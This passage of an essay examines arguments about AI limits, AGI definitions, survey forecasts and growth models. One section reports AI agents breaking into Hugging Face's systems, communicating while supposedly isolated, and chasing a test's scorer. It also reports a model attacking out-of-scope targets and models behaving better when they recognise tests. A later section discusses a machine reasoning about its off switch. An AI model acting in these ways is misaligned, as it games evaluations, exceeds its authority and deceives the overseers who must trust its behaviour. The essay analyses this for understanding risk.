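2. *Bridging premise:* the machines I have seen are a fair sample of all the machines that people could build.
3. Therefore no machine can do X.

Turing rejected the premise that the limits of existing machines would also apply to future ones. The machines people had seen were each designed for a narrow purpose, and he thought many of their limitations came from having very little storage. He compared critics who relied on this premise to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

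A recent example from mathematics shows how quickly a limit inferred from present systems can become outdated. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath collection of difficult mathematics problems. The best AI system then solved about 5 per cent of the tier's 50 problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

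The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch replaced the original set in June 2026 with a corrected one of 43 problems. The corrections addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the early systems may have failed partly because of faulty problems. But this can explain only a little of the change. If the same share of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, 29 were sound, and a score of 5 per cent means two or three correct answers, at most about a tenth of the sound problems.

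It would be just as hasty to conclude from FrontierMath that AI will soon overcome every other limit. That would repeat the first-step fallacy, with Astra in place of Deep Blue. Mitchell points out that people tend to test machines on tasks people find hard, such as chess and advanced mathematics, whereas machines have often struggled most with what people do without thinking. In 2021 her examples included walking down a crowded pavement and carrying on a conversation. Chatbots have since become very good at conversation, but that is little evidence that machines will soon be able to walk down a crowded pavement.

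Her own claims about limits mostly avoid the mistake that Turing described. She wrote that charades needed abilities far beyond anything AI could accomplish "today". That claim covers only the time when she wrote it, so a machine that plays charades brilliantly in 2030 would not refute it.

Some limits apply to all machines, but a list of failures by present systems is not enough to establish one. Turing accepted that every digital computer has some questions it cannot answer correctly, because mathematicians had proved this. The proof also covers computers that nobody has built yet. (Turing added that nobody had proved people to be free of such limits.) A critic who says that no AI will ever write a great novel needs a similar argument, one that identifies something that writing a great novel requires and that no machine could have.

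### From a possible future to a present duty

Nordmann's main target was a way of talking about the future in which the word "if" gets lost. His subject was nanotechnology and the enhancement of human beings, but one of his examples concerns AI. The futurologist Ian Pearson, among others, had proposed changing criminal law so that courts could hold machines responsible. In full, the argument would be:

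1. If machine intelligence keeps developing, machines will act more and more independently.
2. If they do, criminal law will need a way to hold them responsible.
3. *Bridging premise:* machines will become that independent, and soon enough that legislators must act now.
4. Therefore legislators should change the criminal law.

Nordmann calls this pattern "if and then". The sentence begins with a possibility and ends with a demand on people today, as though the possibility had already come true. He calls this "foreshortening the conditional". For example, he accepts that if doctors could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research will achieve this soon is already complicit in murder.

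He has two other objections besides the sleight of hand. One is that ethical concern is scarce, so people who devote it to incredible futures have less for developments already under way. The other is that we have no good standpoint from which to judge a future in which human beings, and so perhaps their values, would be different. He contrasts this with global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow or stop it.

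In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that the focus on speculation was a distraction. If ethicists refused to discuss scenarios that seemed too speculative, scientists would have no ethical guidance while they were still deciding what to develop. She argued that people should concentrate on whatever would do the most good. That depends only partly on probability, since a sufficiently terrible outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely. For example, a 1 per cent chance of losing a million lives is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, twice that of a 50 per cent chance of losing 10,000.

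Roache's reply is persuasive about which subjects deserve attention, but it does not justify the foreshortened arguments. Her calculation depends on giving the remote danger a probability of 1 per cent. Someone who drops the "if" in effect treats that probability as 100 per cent, which makes the danger look a hundred times more important than it is. Nordmann could also answer that for some imagined technologies nobody has any basis for choosing between 1 per cent and one in a billion.

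For AI, people now have more basis for an estimate than they did when Nordmann wrote in 2007, whereas immortality looks about as remote as it did then. Nordmann criticised Bostrom for claiming that assuming AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom had concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann was right that uncertainty about two possibilities does not make them equally likely. But Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, and less than twenty years later the head of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. Whether or not that was true, the possibility had clearly deserved consideration.

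Several methods now exist for studying possible futures without treating them as facts. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* mentions "techno-moral scenarios" and ethical technology assessment, among others. It also notes that most of their developers admit that early reflection can become too speculative while a technology's development and uses are still very uncertain.

Writers on hype have applied Nordmann's kind of criticism to AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that ordinary hype makes people fear missing a brief opportunity and usually ends in disappointment. In *deep hype*, the promise is to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so almost nobody can check it in the present, and investors can go on believing it. AGI is also vaguely defined, so a company that promises it can redefine the goal and carry on, whereas a company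 that promises a new kind of insulin will find it hard to recover if the insulin doesn't work.

This describes promises with neither a capability level nor a period well. It applies less well to Amodei's forecast about software engineers, which anyone can check early in 2027. Belsunces Gonçalves bases his account on statements by leading promoters of AGI, and investors' motives for believing them do not settle whether AGI is possible. Sceptics can also use vagueness to avoid being proved wrong, because someone who says that machines will never have "real" intelligence can redefine the word after each new success.

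### From today's behaviour to a superintelligence's

Arguments about human extinction from AI usually concern machines that don't exist yet. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that scenarios in which AI pursues goals contrary to human interests typically assume AGI or even superintelligence. People can observe only weaker systems, so both sides of the debate argue from how those behave.

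Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues from the way developers train current systems. Most of the best ones undergo *reinforcement learning*, in which a program adjusts the system so that it collects more of a numerical reward. The argument runs:

1. Developers can train a system to become excellent at collecting almost any reward, including a pointless one.
2. The reward determines the system's final goal, meaning what it pursues for its own sake.
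3. *Bridging premise:* developers will create superintelligence by the same kind of training, and its goals will form in the same way.
4. Therefore a superintelligence could have bad goals.

Dung supports the first premise with examples from video games, where systems have often collected points without playing as their designers intended, such as by moving in circles forever. He states the bridging premise as a condition and admits that it might fail. Perhaps only certain rewards can produce a system that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks, which would limit the goals such a system could have. The reasoning may also not apply to systems trained in other ways.

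He concludes only that a superintelligence *could* have bad goals, and one clear case of a capable system with the wrong aim is strong evidence for that. An optimist who argues that superintelligence *will* be safe because today's models are helpful needs much more evidence, since a thousand examples of good behaviour do not rule out a disastrous exception.

The behaviour of present systems, good or bad, is evidence about superintelligence only under four conditions. The later system has to acquire its goals in a similar way. The tests have to resemble the situations it will face, including the opportunities it will have. A bank that has only ever left a cashier alone with ten pounds learns little about whether he would steal a million. The present system must not behave differently because it recognises a test. Researchers also need to know how the behaviour changes as systems become more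 capable, since a fault that shrinks with each new model supports a different forecast from one that grows.

Two results from 2026 make the strongest case for pessimism. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked. They were far more capable than a game-playing program that moves in circles, but they too focused on the score instead of the task the test's designers intended.

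The other result suggests that more capable models may behave worse. In simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. TNW reports that it completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The difference may reflect skill more than intentions, since the figures include only completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail.

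Optimists can point out that training also improves behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, taught models to reason through written rules against deception before acting, then tested them for covert actions, such as hiding information the user needed. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in situations unlike those used in training. If developers can achieve this with each new generation of models, they might keep correcting faults all the way to superintelligence.

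But the models often recognised that researchers were testing them, and Schoen and colleagues found that this recognition made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. The problem gets worse as systems become more capable, because they should be better at telling a test from reality. They could also have a reason to behave well during the test, if they wanted people to give them more freedom afterwards.

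Neither case justifies confidence about superintelligence. The pessimists' evidence seems to apply better to it, though, because a system could fake good behaviour to look safe but would have no such reason to fake an attack on Hugging Face. The incidents of 2026 show that current training can produce capable systems that pursue the wrong aims, but not that developers will still be unable to prevent this when superintelligence arrives.

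### One word for two kinds of intelligence

An argument can also pass from one kind of system to another because a word changes its meaning. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think this happens in the standard argument that superintelligence threatens human survival:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
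3. *Bridging premise:* "intelligence" means the same thing in both of these statements.
4. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The name comes from axes at right angles to each other. His famous example is a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them.

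Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think they are about different kinds of intelligence. The claim about superintelligence concerns *general intelligence*, the whole range of human mental abilities and more, while the orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If so, the two premises cannot be combined into a valid argument.

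Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If the argument is about general intelligence, they ask why the machine would not reflect on its goals, as people do, and realise that paperclips are not worth killing for. If it is about instrumental intelligence, they ask how the machine becomes dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it is no threat because it considers nothing beyond the board. To threaten people, an improved version would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. They see no reason why a machine that can think this broadly could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

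*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* presented the argument online in the hope that readers would find any oversights. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. A game-playing machine has a reason to think about its off switch, because it would lose games if it were turned off. It can also think about ethics, but it will judge any proposed new goal by its existing one. A paperclip maximiser that considers devoting itself to ecosystems instead will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and will normally keep its current goal.

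Häggström imagines one exception, in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser obeys, it will get a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. It calculates that obeying will result in more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. It can therefore reflect on its goals and even change them using only instrumental intelligence.

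Häggström admits that his defence is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. The defence would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that an agent who knows them will necessarily act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks this possibility reduces the risk without removing it. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

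Dung disputes the claim that knowing what is right must motivate an agent to do it. About 41 per cent of the specialists in a 2020 survey of philosophers accepted or leaned towards a view of this kind. But Dung argues that even its strongest version is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, philosophers who hold this view would reach the conclusion, "not comforting" in Dung's words, that the machine had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

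These replies seem to answer the charge of ambiguity. A machine that can think about ethics will not necessarily care about it, and the word "intelligence" can keep the same meaning throughout. However, the replies defend only the possibility of a superintelligence with terrible goals. Whether the systems that companies build will have stable final goals, and which ones, depends on how they are trained, so evidence from current systems becomes relevant again.

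The two sides also agree that AI could be very dangerous without being superintelligent, which matters more for the next few years. Müller and Cannon warn that highly capable instrumental AI below that level could cause very great damage, perhaps a catastrophe. Dung thinks an AI could plausibly overpower humanity if it were superior only in some strategically important fields.

### Naming the system in each premise

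Readers can find a missing bridging premise by replacing each use of the word "AI" in an argument with the particular system it refers to, and adding a date. If the same system appears throughout, the argument needs no bridging premise. If two systems appear, readers can write down what is supposed to link them and check what supports that link. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave programmers similar advice in 1976, in a passage that Mitchell quotes. He said that a programmer who has named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone can still be convinced that it understands.

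Someone might argue, "AI can't even book a restaurant, so it's absurd to worry about AI harming millions of people." With the systems named, the argument becomes "The assistant on my phone got a booking wrong in October 2026, so no system built before 2050 could harm millions of people." The speaker then has to claim either that no later system will be much better than the phone assistant or that a system has to be good at bookings to be dangerous. METR's trend counts against the first claim, and jagged capability counts against the second, since a system can be very bad at bookings but very good at breaking into power stations.

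The same substitution can show that an argument is sound as it stands. "AI can find unknown flaws in well-defended computers, so hospitals should fix their software faster" becomes "GPT-6 Astra can find such flaws, so hospitals should protect themselves against people who use GPT-6 Astra." The premise and conclusion are about the same system in the same year. A hospital manager may still question how good Astra is or who has access to it, but doesn't need an opinion about superintelligence.

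Most arguments about the far future need a link between earlier and later systems, and some have one. Someone arguing from human-level AI to superintelligence may offer recursive improvement, but must then defend it against Thorstad's objections. An argument from Astra to the models of 2027 can rely on a measured trend and a similar training method. That may be enough over such a short gap, but the same link would be much weaker for the models of 2050.

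## How the definition changes the forecast

Forecasts of AI differ partly because people disagree about the future and partly because they have answered different questions. One way to separate these causes is to ask similar people different questions. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has done this in four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. In each survey, the forecast dates for two descriptions of what sounds like the same machine were more than fifty years apart.

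### Every task and every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Some estimated when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would be possible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated the date of *full automation of labour* (FAOL). The survey described FAOL in nearly the same words, as the point when unaided machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people.

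Both groups had to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine counts once somebody could build it, even if no employer has bought one.

Taken together, the 1,714 researchers who answered the HLMI question gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047, while the 774 who answered the FAOL question gave a 50 per cent chance of FAOL by 2116.

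Each researcher saw a randomly chosen question, so the two groups should have held much the same opinions about AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that, on average, 96 per cent of the people who saw a question answered it, so sceptics or enthusiasts can't have skipped one of the questions in large numbers.

The order of the dates is also odd, because the researchers put full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI when it should arrive no later than HLMI. Every occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon's tasks, for example, include reading scans, cutting, stitching and explaining risks to patients. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in every occupation.

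The 69-year gap probably exaggerates how differently the two groups thought, because of how Grace and colleagues combined the answers. They fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's three pairs of a year and a probability, then averaged the curves. The 50 per cent date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50 per cent. If six out of ten researchers were sure of 2040 and the other four were sure of 2200, the average curve would cross 50 per cent in 2040. If two of the six switched to 2200, it would cross 160 years later. Real answers are more spread out, but a small change in opinion can still move the date a long way if the average curve is nearly flat around 50 per cent. The dates for a 10 per cent chance were much closer together, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

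Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement. But Grace and colleagues used the same method for both questions, so the method can enlarge a difference between the groups but is unlikely to have created one.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are so far apart, but they point out two other differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group may have allowed for wars or other disasters that would delay AI. This could explain some of the gap, but the disasters would have to be both likely and lasting. If the researchers surveyed thought HLMI was 80 per cent likely by 2116 without such disruption, then to account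 for the gap they would also have to think there was a nearly 40 per cent chance that something would prevent it for the rest of the century and beyond.

The FAOL group also had to estimate first when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. The HLMI group did not do this exercise, and may have pictured an ordinary task when they read "every task".

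Another answer in the same survey suggests that researchers did not take "every task" literally. The 2024 preprint of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports forecasts for 39 tasks, one of which was to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Researchers expected to wait 27 years for an even chance of that, but only 24 years for HLMI. Yet a machine that does every task better than human workers would have to do mathematicians' work too. It seems more likely that few researchers had mathematicians in mind, although the two dates can be reconciled, since human mathematicians can't solve such problems on demand either. Both dates may also be much too late, because OpenAI claimed a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations less than three years after the survey.

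The preprint also suggests that researchers may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, which would make the robots needed for FAOL an extra hurdle. The researchers' own lists of the last jobs to be automated don't fit this explanation well. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, which is similar to their own (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). Apart from some of the healthcare jobs, these mostly involve mental work.

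They may also have read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) made this easy mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, where they write that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models drafted most of that text and human researchers checked it, but neither corrected the error.

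The exercise about jobs seems the best of these explanations, but nobody has tested it. AI Impacts could test it by asking some respondents the FAOL question without the questions about truck drivers and surgeons. If the FAOL date then moved close to the HLMI date, the order in which people thought about things would explain most of the gap.

Even with one definition, the forecast depends on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents named the year by which they thought a milestone would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within a fixed number of years. For HLMI, the 50 per cent point was 17 years ahead with the first method and 34 years ahead with the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they weighted them equally. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between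 roughly 2040 and 2057.

### Four surveys from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the forecast date for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the date for automating all occupations to 2098.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
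|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give 2059 for HLMI in 2022. That was the figure AI Impacts first published, and it became 2060 after small corrections to the data.)

The choice of definition affects the trend as well as the dates. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later. AI researchers in 2022 could therefore appear slightly more optimistic about progress than in 2016, or much less so, depending on the question. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier, and FAOL has moved much further.

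The dates from 2024 are better evidence of what researchers thought then than of what they think now, because the researchers answered eight months before OpenAI released GPT-5 and 21 months before GPT-6 Astra. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio says the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, a representative sample would give an average date earlier than 2042.

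### Metaculus and the expert panels

On Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, the predicted dates for two questions about "general" AI are about four years apart. In late July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari video game. The "first general AI system" must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. Assembling the car requires a robot, so software that could do every office job would fail without one.

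This comparison is weaker than the one between HLMI and FAOL because Metaculus users choose which questions to answer. But the two groups come from the same website and probably overlap a good deal, so the harder tests are the most likely reason for the later date.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of a fixed panel, whose experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also surveys *superforecasters*, generalists with excellent records of prediction. In spring 2026 it asked about AGI, which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

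Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, where "arrives" means that most of the panel agrees that it exists. This condition is easy to omit when quoting the dates. The experts gave a median chance of 80 per cent that it would be met. A forecaster with exactly these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent, and the date of an even chance some years after 2050.

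The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses broad milestones and a much narrower one, the "automated coder", which is a system that could replace all the coders at a company trying to build AGI. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030. His median for the automated coder can't be later than that, because coding is a cognitive task. Quoting a date for the automated coder as a date for AGI therefore makes the AGI forecast look earlier than it is.

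| Who answered | Capability | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Weakly general AI: four modest tests | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | At least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system: four harder tests, one with a robot | 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
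| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | FAOL: every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2098 |

HLMI looks like a harder standard than the panel's AGI, because only HLMI includes physical tasks, yet it has the earlier date in this table. The table therefore doesn't show that harder definitions produce later dates. The rows also differ in who answered, which has a large effect by itself. In the 2023 survey, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, although everyone had read the same definition. Portfolio gives another example from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of US working hours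 by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10 per cent.

The 18-year gap between the forecasts for Metaculus's "first general AI system" and the panel's AGI could come from different definitions, different forecasters or both. The panel's definition sets a much higher standard for mental work, which would make its forecast later. Metaculus users may also be more enthusiastic about AI than the panel's economists. Separating the two effects would require asking the panel Metaculus's question, or asking Metaculus users the panel's.

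Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll that asked the same people about different levels of AI capability. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online in October 2026. When asked about AGI, defined as AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, 22.3 per cent said it already existed. For superintelligence, defined as AI that considerably surpasses the best experts, the figure was 5.9 per cent. These percentages represent about 23 and 6 people, so they are a poor guide to what researchers in general believe, but they do show that respondents distinguished between the two definitions. However, 26.2 per cent said AI could already improve itself repeatedly with little human help, so at least a few of them must think AI can do this without being AGI.

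### The risk by 2100 and over a thousand years

Changing the period can affect a forecast as much as changing the capability. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute reported an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Half of the 22 participants were concerned about AI and half were sceptical. The concerned group were specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They discussed the subject over several weeks and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

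At the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12 per cent. Neither side had moved much towards the other. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, so they disagreed about what such AI would do, not about how capable it would become.

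The concerned group's figure for the period to 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but the gap was far smaller over the next thousand years. For that period, the concerned group gave a median of 40 per cent and the sceptics gave 30 per cent.

The thousand-year question also covered a wider range of harms, including large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics may have thought that AI would take centuries to do serious damage, or that it would make people miserable without killing them, and the two medians aren't enough to tell which mattered more.

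By contrast, forecasts differed little when AI Impacts changed only the period. In its 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would ever cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another 655 estimated the chance of this within the next 100 years. The median was 5 per cent in both groups, and the mean was 16.2 per cent in the first and 14.4 per cent in the second. Perhaps these researchers thought that if such a catastrophe happened at all, it would happen within a century. Or perhaps many of them paid little attention to the period and would have answered "about 5 per cent" however long it was. Either way, the result suggests that the wider range of harms partly explains why forecasts changed in the adversarial collaboration.

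A third version, which 661 researchers answered, asked about the chance of the same outcome from human inability to control "future advanced AI systems". Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so its probability can't be higher than the total. But the median was 10 per cent, twice as high as for the general question, and the 2022 survey had the same two medians. As with HLMI and FAOL, two random groups gave answers that one person couldn't consistently hold together. Describing how the disaster happens may make it easier to imagine. The words "advanced AI systems" may also have made people think of a more capable machine than "AI advances" did.

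### Acemoglu's estimate of productivity growth

Economists disagree about AI and growth by even larger factors, and much of the difference comes from the capability they assume. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States over ten years. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. His calculation is a short multiplication:

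1. AI can affect about 19.9 per cent of the work in the economy.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of that work within ten years, which leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or about 4.6 per cent of all work.
3. Where firms use it, AI saves about 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour accounts for a little over half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by about 14.4 per cent.
4. The gain in productivity is 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66 per cent.

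This is the total for the decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments behind the cost savings had tested AI on tasks that were easy to learn. After allowing for harder tasks, he lowered the estimate to 0.53 per cent.

The capability level is implicit in the inputs. The first figure comes from a study of what language models of GPT-4's generation could help with. The 27 per cent is the average from two experiments with early tools, one on writing and one on customer support. The result is a forecast about near-term AI, specifically the AI of 2023 as firms gradually adopt it. Someone could accept every step and still expect enormous growth from the systems of 2033.

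Larger numbers in the same formula produce larger gains, but not spectacular ones. If the share of work AI could affect, the share of that work firms used it for and the savings from each use all doubled, the gain would be eight times as large, or about 5.3 per cent over the decade. If AI affected all work and every firm used it, with savings still at 14.4 per cent, productivity would rise by 14.4 per cent, or about 1.35 per cent a year. Even then, the calculation would describe people doing the same things as today at a lower cost. It leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which Acemoglu did not expect to matter much within ten years. The formula is also an approximation that works only for small changes, so it can't describe an economy in which machines have replaced nearly everyone.

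### Growth models that assume AGI

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that AI will eventually be able to perform all the tasks that people can, so they don't need to estimate how much of today's work it can affect. They work out what would happen to output and wages as AI reaches that level, which takes twenty years in one scenario and five in a more aggressive one.

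This assumption removes the usual brake on growth. In an ordinary economy, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If machines can do all the work, including operating and building other machines, twice as many machines can produce twice as much. In the simplest model of this kind, output *Y* is proportional to capital *K*:

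*Y* = *AK*

If people invest a fraction *s* of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate

*g* = *sA* − δ

Suppose people invest a quarter of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. If every $3 of capital produces $1 of output a year, *A* is 1/3 and the economy grows by about 3.3 per cent a year, which would be good for a rich country but not revolutionary. If every $1 of capital produces $1 of output a year, the economy grows by 20 per cent a year and doubles in less than four years. The assumption of AGI makes very fast growth possible, but the growth rate still depends on how much the machines cost and how much they produce.

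Economists who all assume AGI can still disagree about its effects on growth and wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, anything scarce that nobody can produce more of, such as land or certain minerals, can hold growth back. Wages depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. If there is no limit, and enough of the work is very complex, people may always have something left to do and wages can rise forever. Wages collapse if there is a limit and machines reach it. They may fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than firms build up the capital to employ them elsewhere.

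Acemoglu's figure is far below growth of 20 per cent a year, but the two forecasts contradict each other only if they are about the same AI systems in the same years. Acemoglu estimated what limited AI would do in ten years, while the growth models describe what AI would do if it could replace all human labour. He could accept Korinek and Suh's mathematics without changing his forecast, as long as he thought AGI would not arrive and spread through the economy within the decade, and they could accept his multiplication as a description of the tools of 2023.

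### Disagreement after the capability is fixed

AI Impacts also asked researchers to suppose that HLMI exists and predict what would follow. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance that it would be thirty years after. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people in all professions was 10 per cent after two years and 60 per cent after thirty. These answers imply that superintelligence will probably follow human-level AI within thirty years, but not within two.

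These medians have barely changed since 2016, when one of them was 50 per cent instead of 60 and the rest were the same. Over the same seven years, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047. Researchers changed their minds about when HLMI would arrive but not about what it would do afterwards, and a survey only about dates would not have shown this.

Researchers disagreed more than the medians suggest. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI research by AI systems would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "about even chance", as one would expect from a divided group. Even assuming HLMI, researchers disagreed about whether it would be good for humanity. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such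 as human extinction.

People sometimes disagree less when they assume the same level of AI capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median of 20 per cent, and superforecasters gave 8 per cent. When forecasters were asked to assume that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18 per cent. Since the specialists had started at 20 per cent, the rise must have come at least partly from the superforecasters. Much of the original gap may therefore have been about whether AI would become that capable, rather than about what such AI could do for research. However, one pilot study is weak evidence, and in the adversarial collaboration,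 by contrast, the two camps expected equally powerful AI and still gave very different estimates of the danger.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. They note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about dates and risks. If so, better definitions will not produce a consensus, though they would make it easier to see which disagreements are real.

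In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace much of the remaining disagreement to beliefs about history. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They think the two camps differ over whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what path technology tends to follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but believes that a new one always takes over and that progress as a whole keeps accelerating. A skeptic can look at the same history and expect AI to level off with nothing to replace it.

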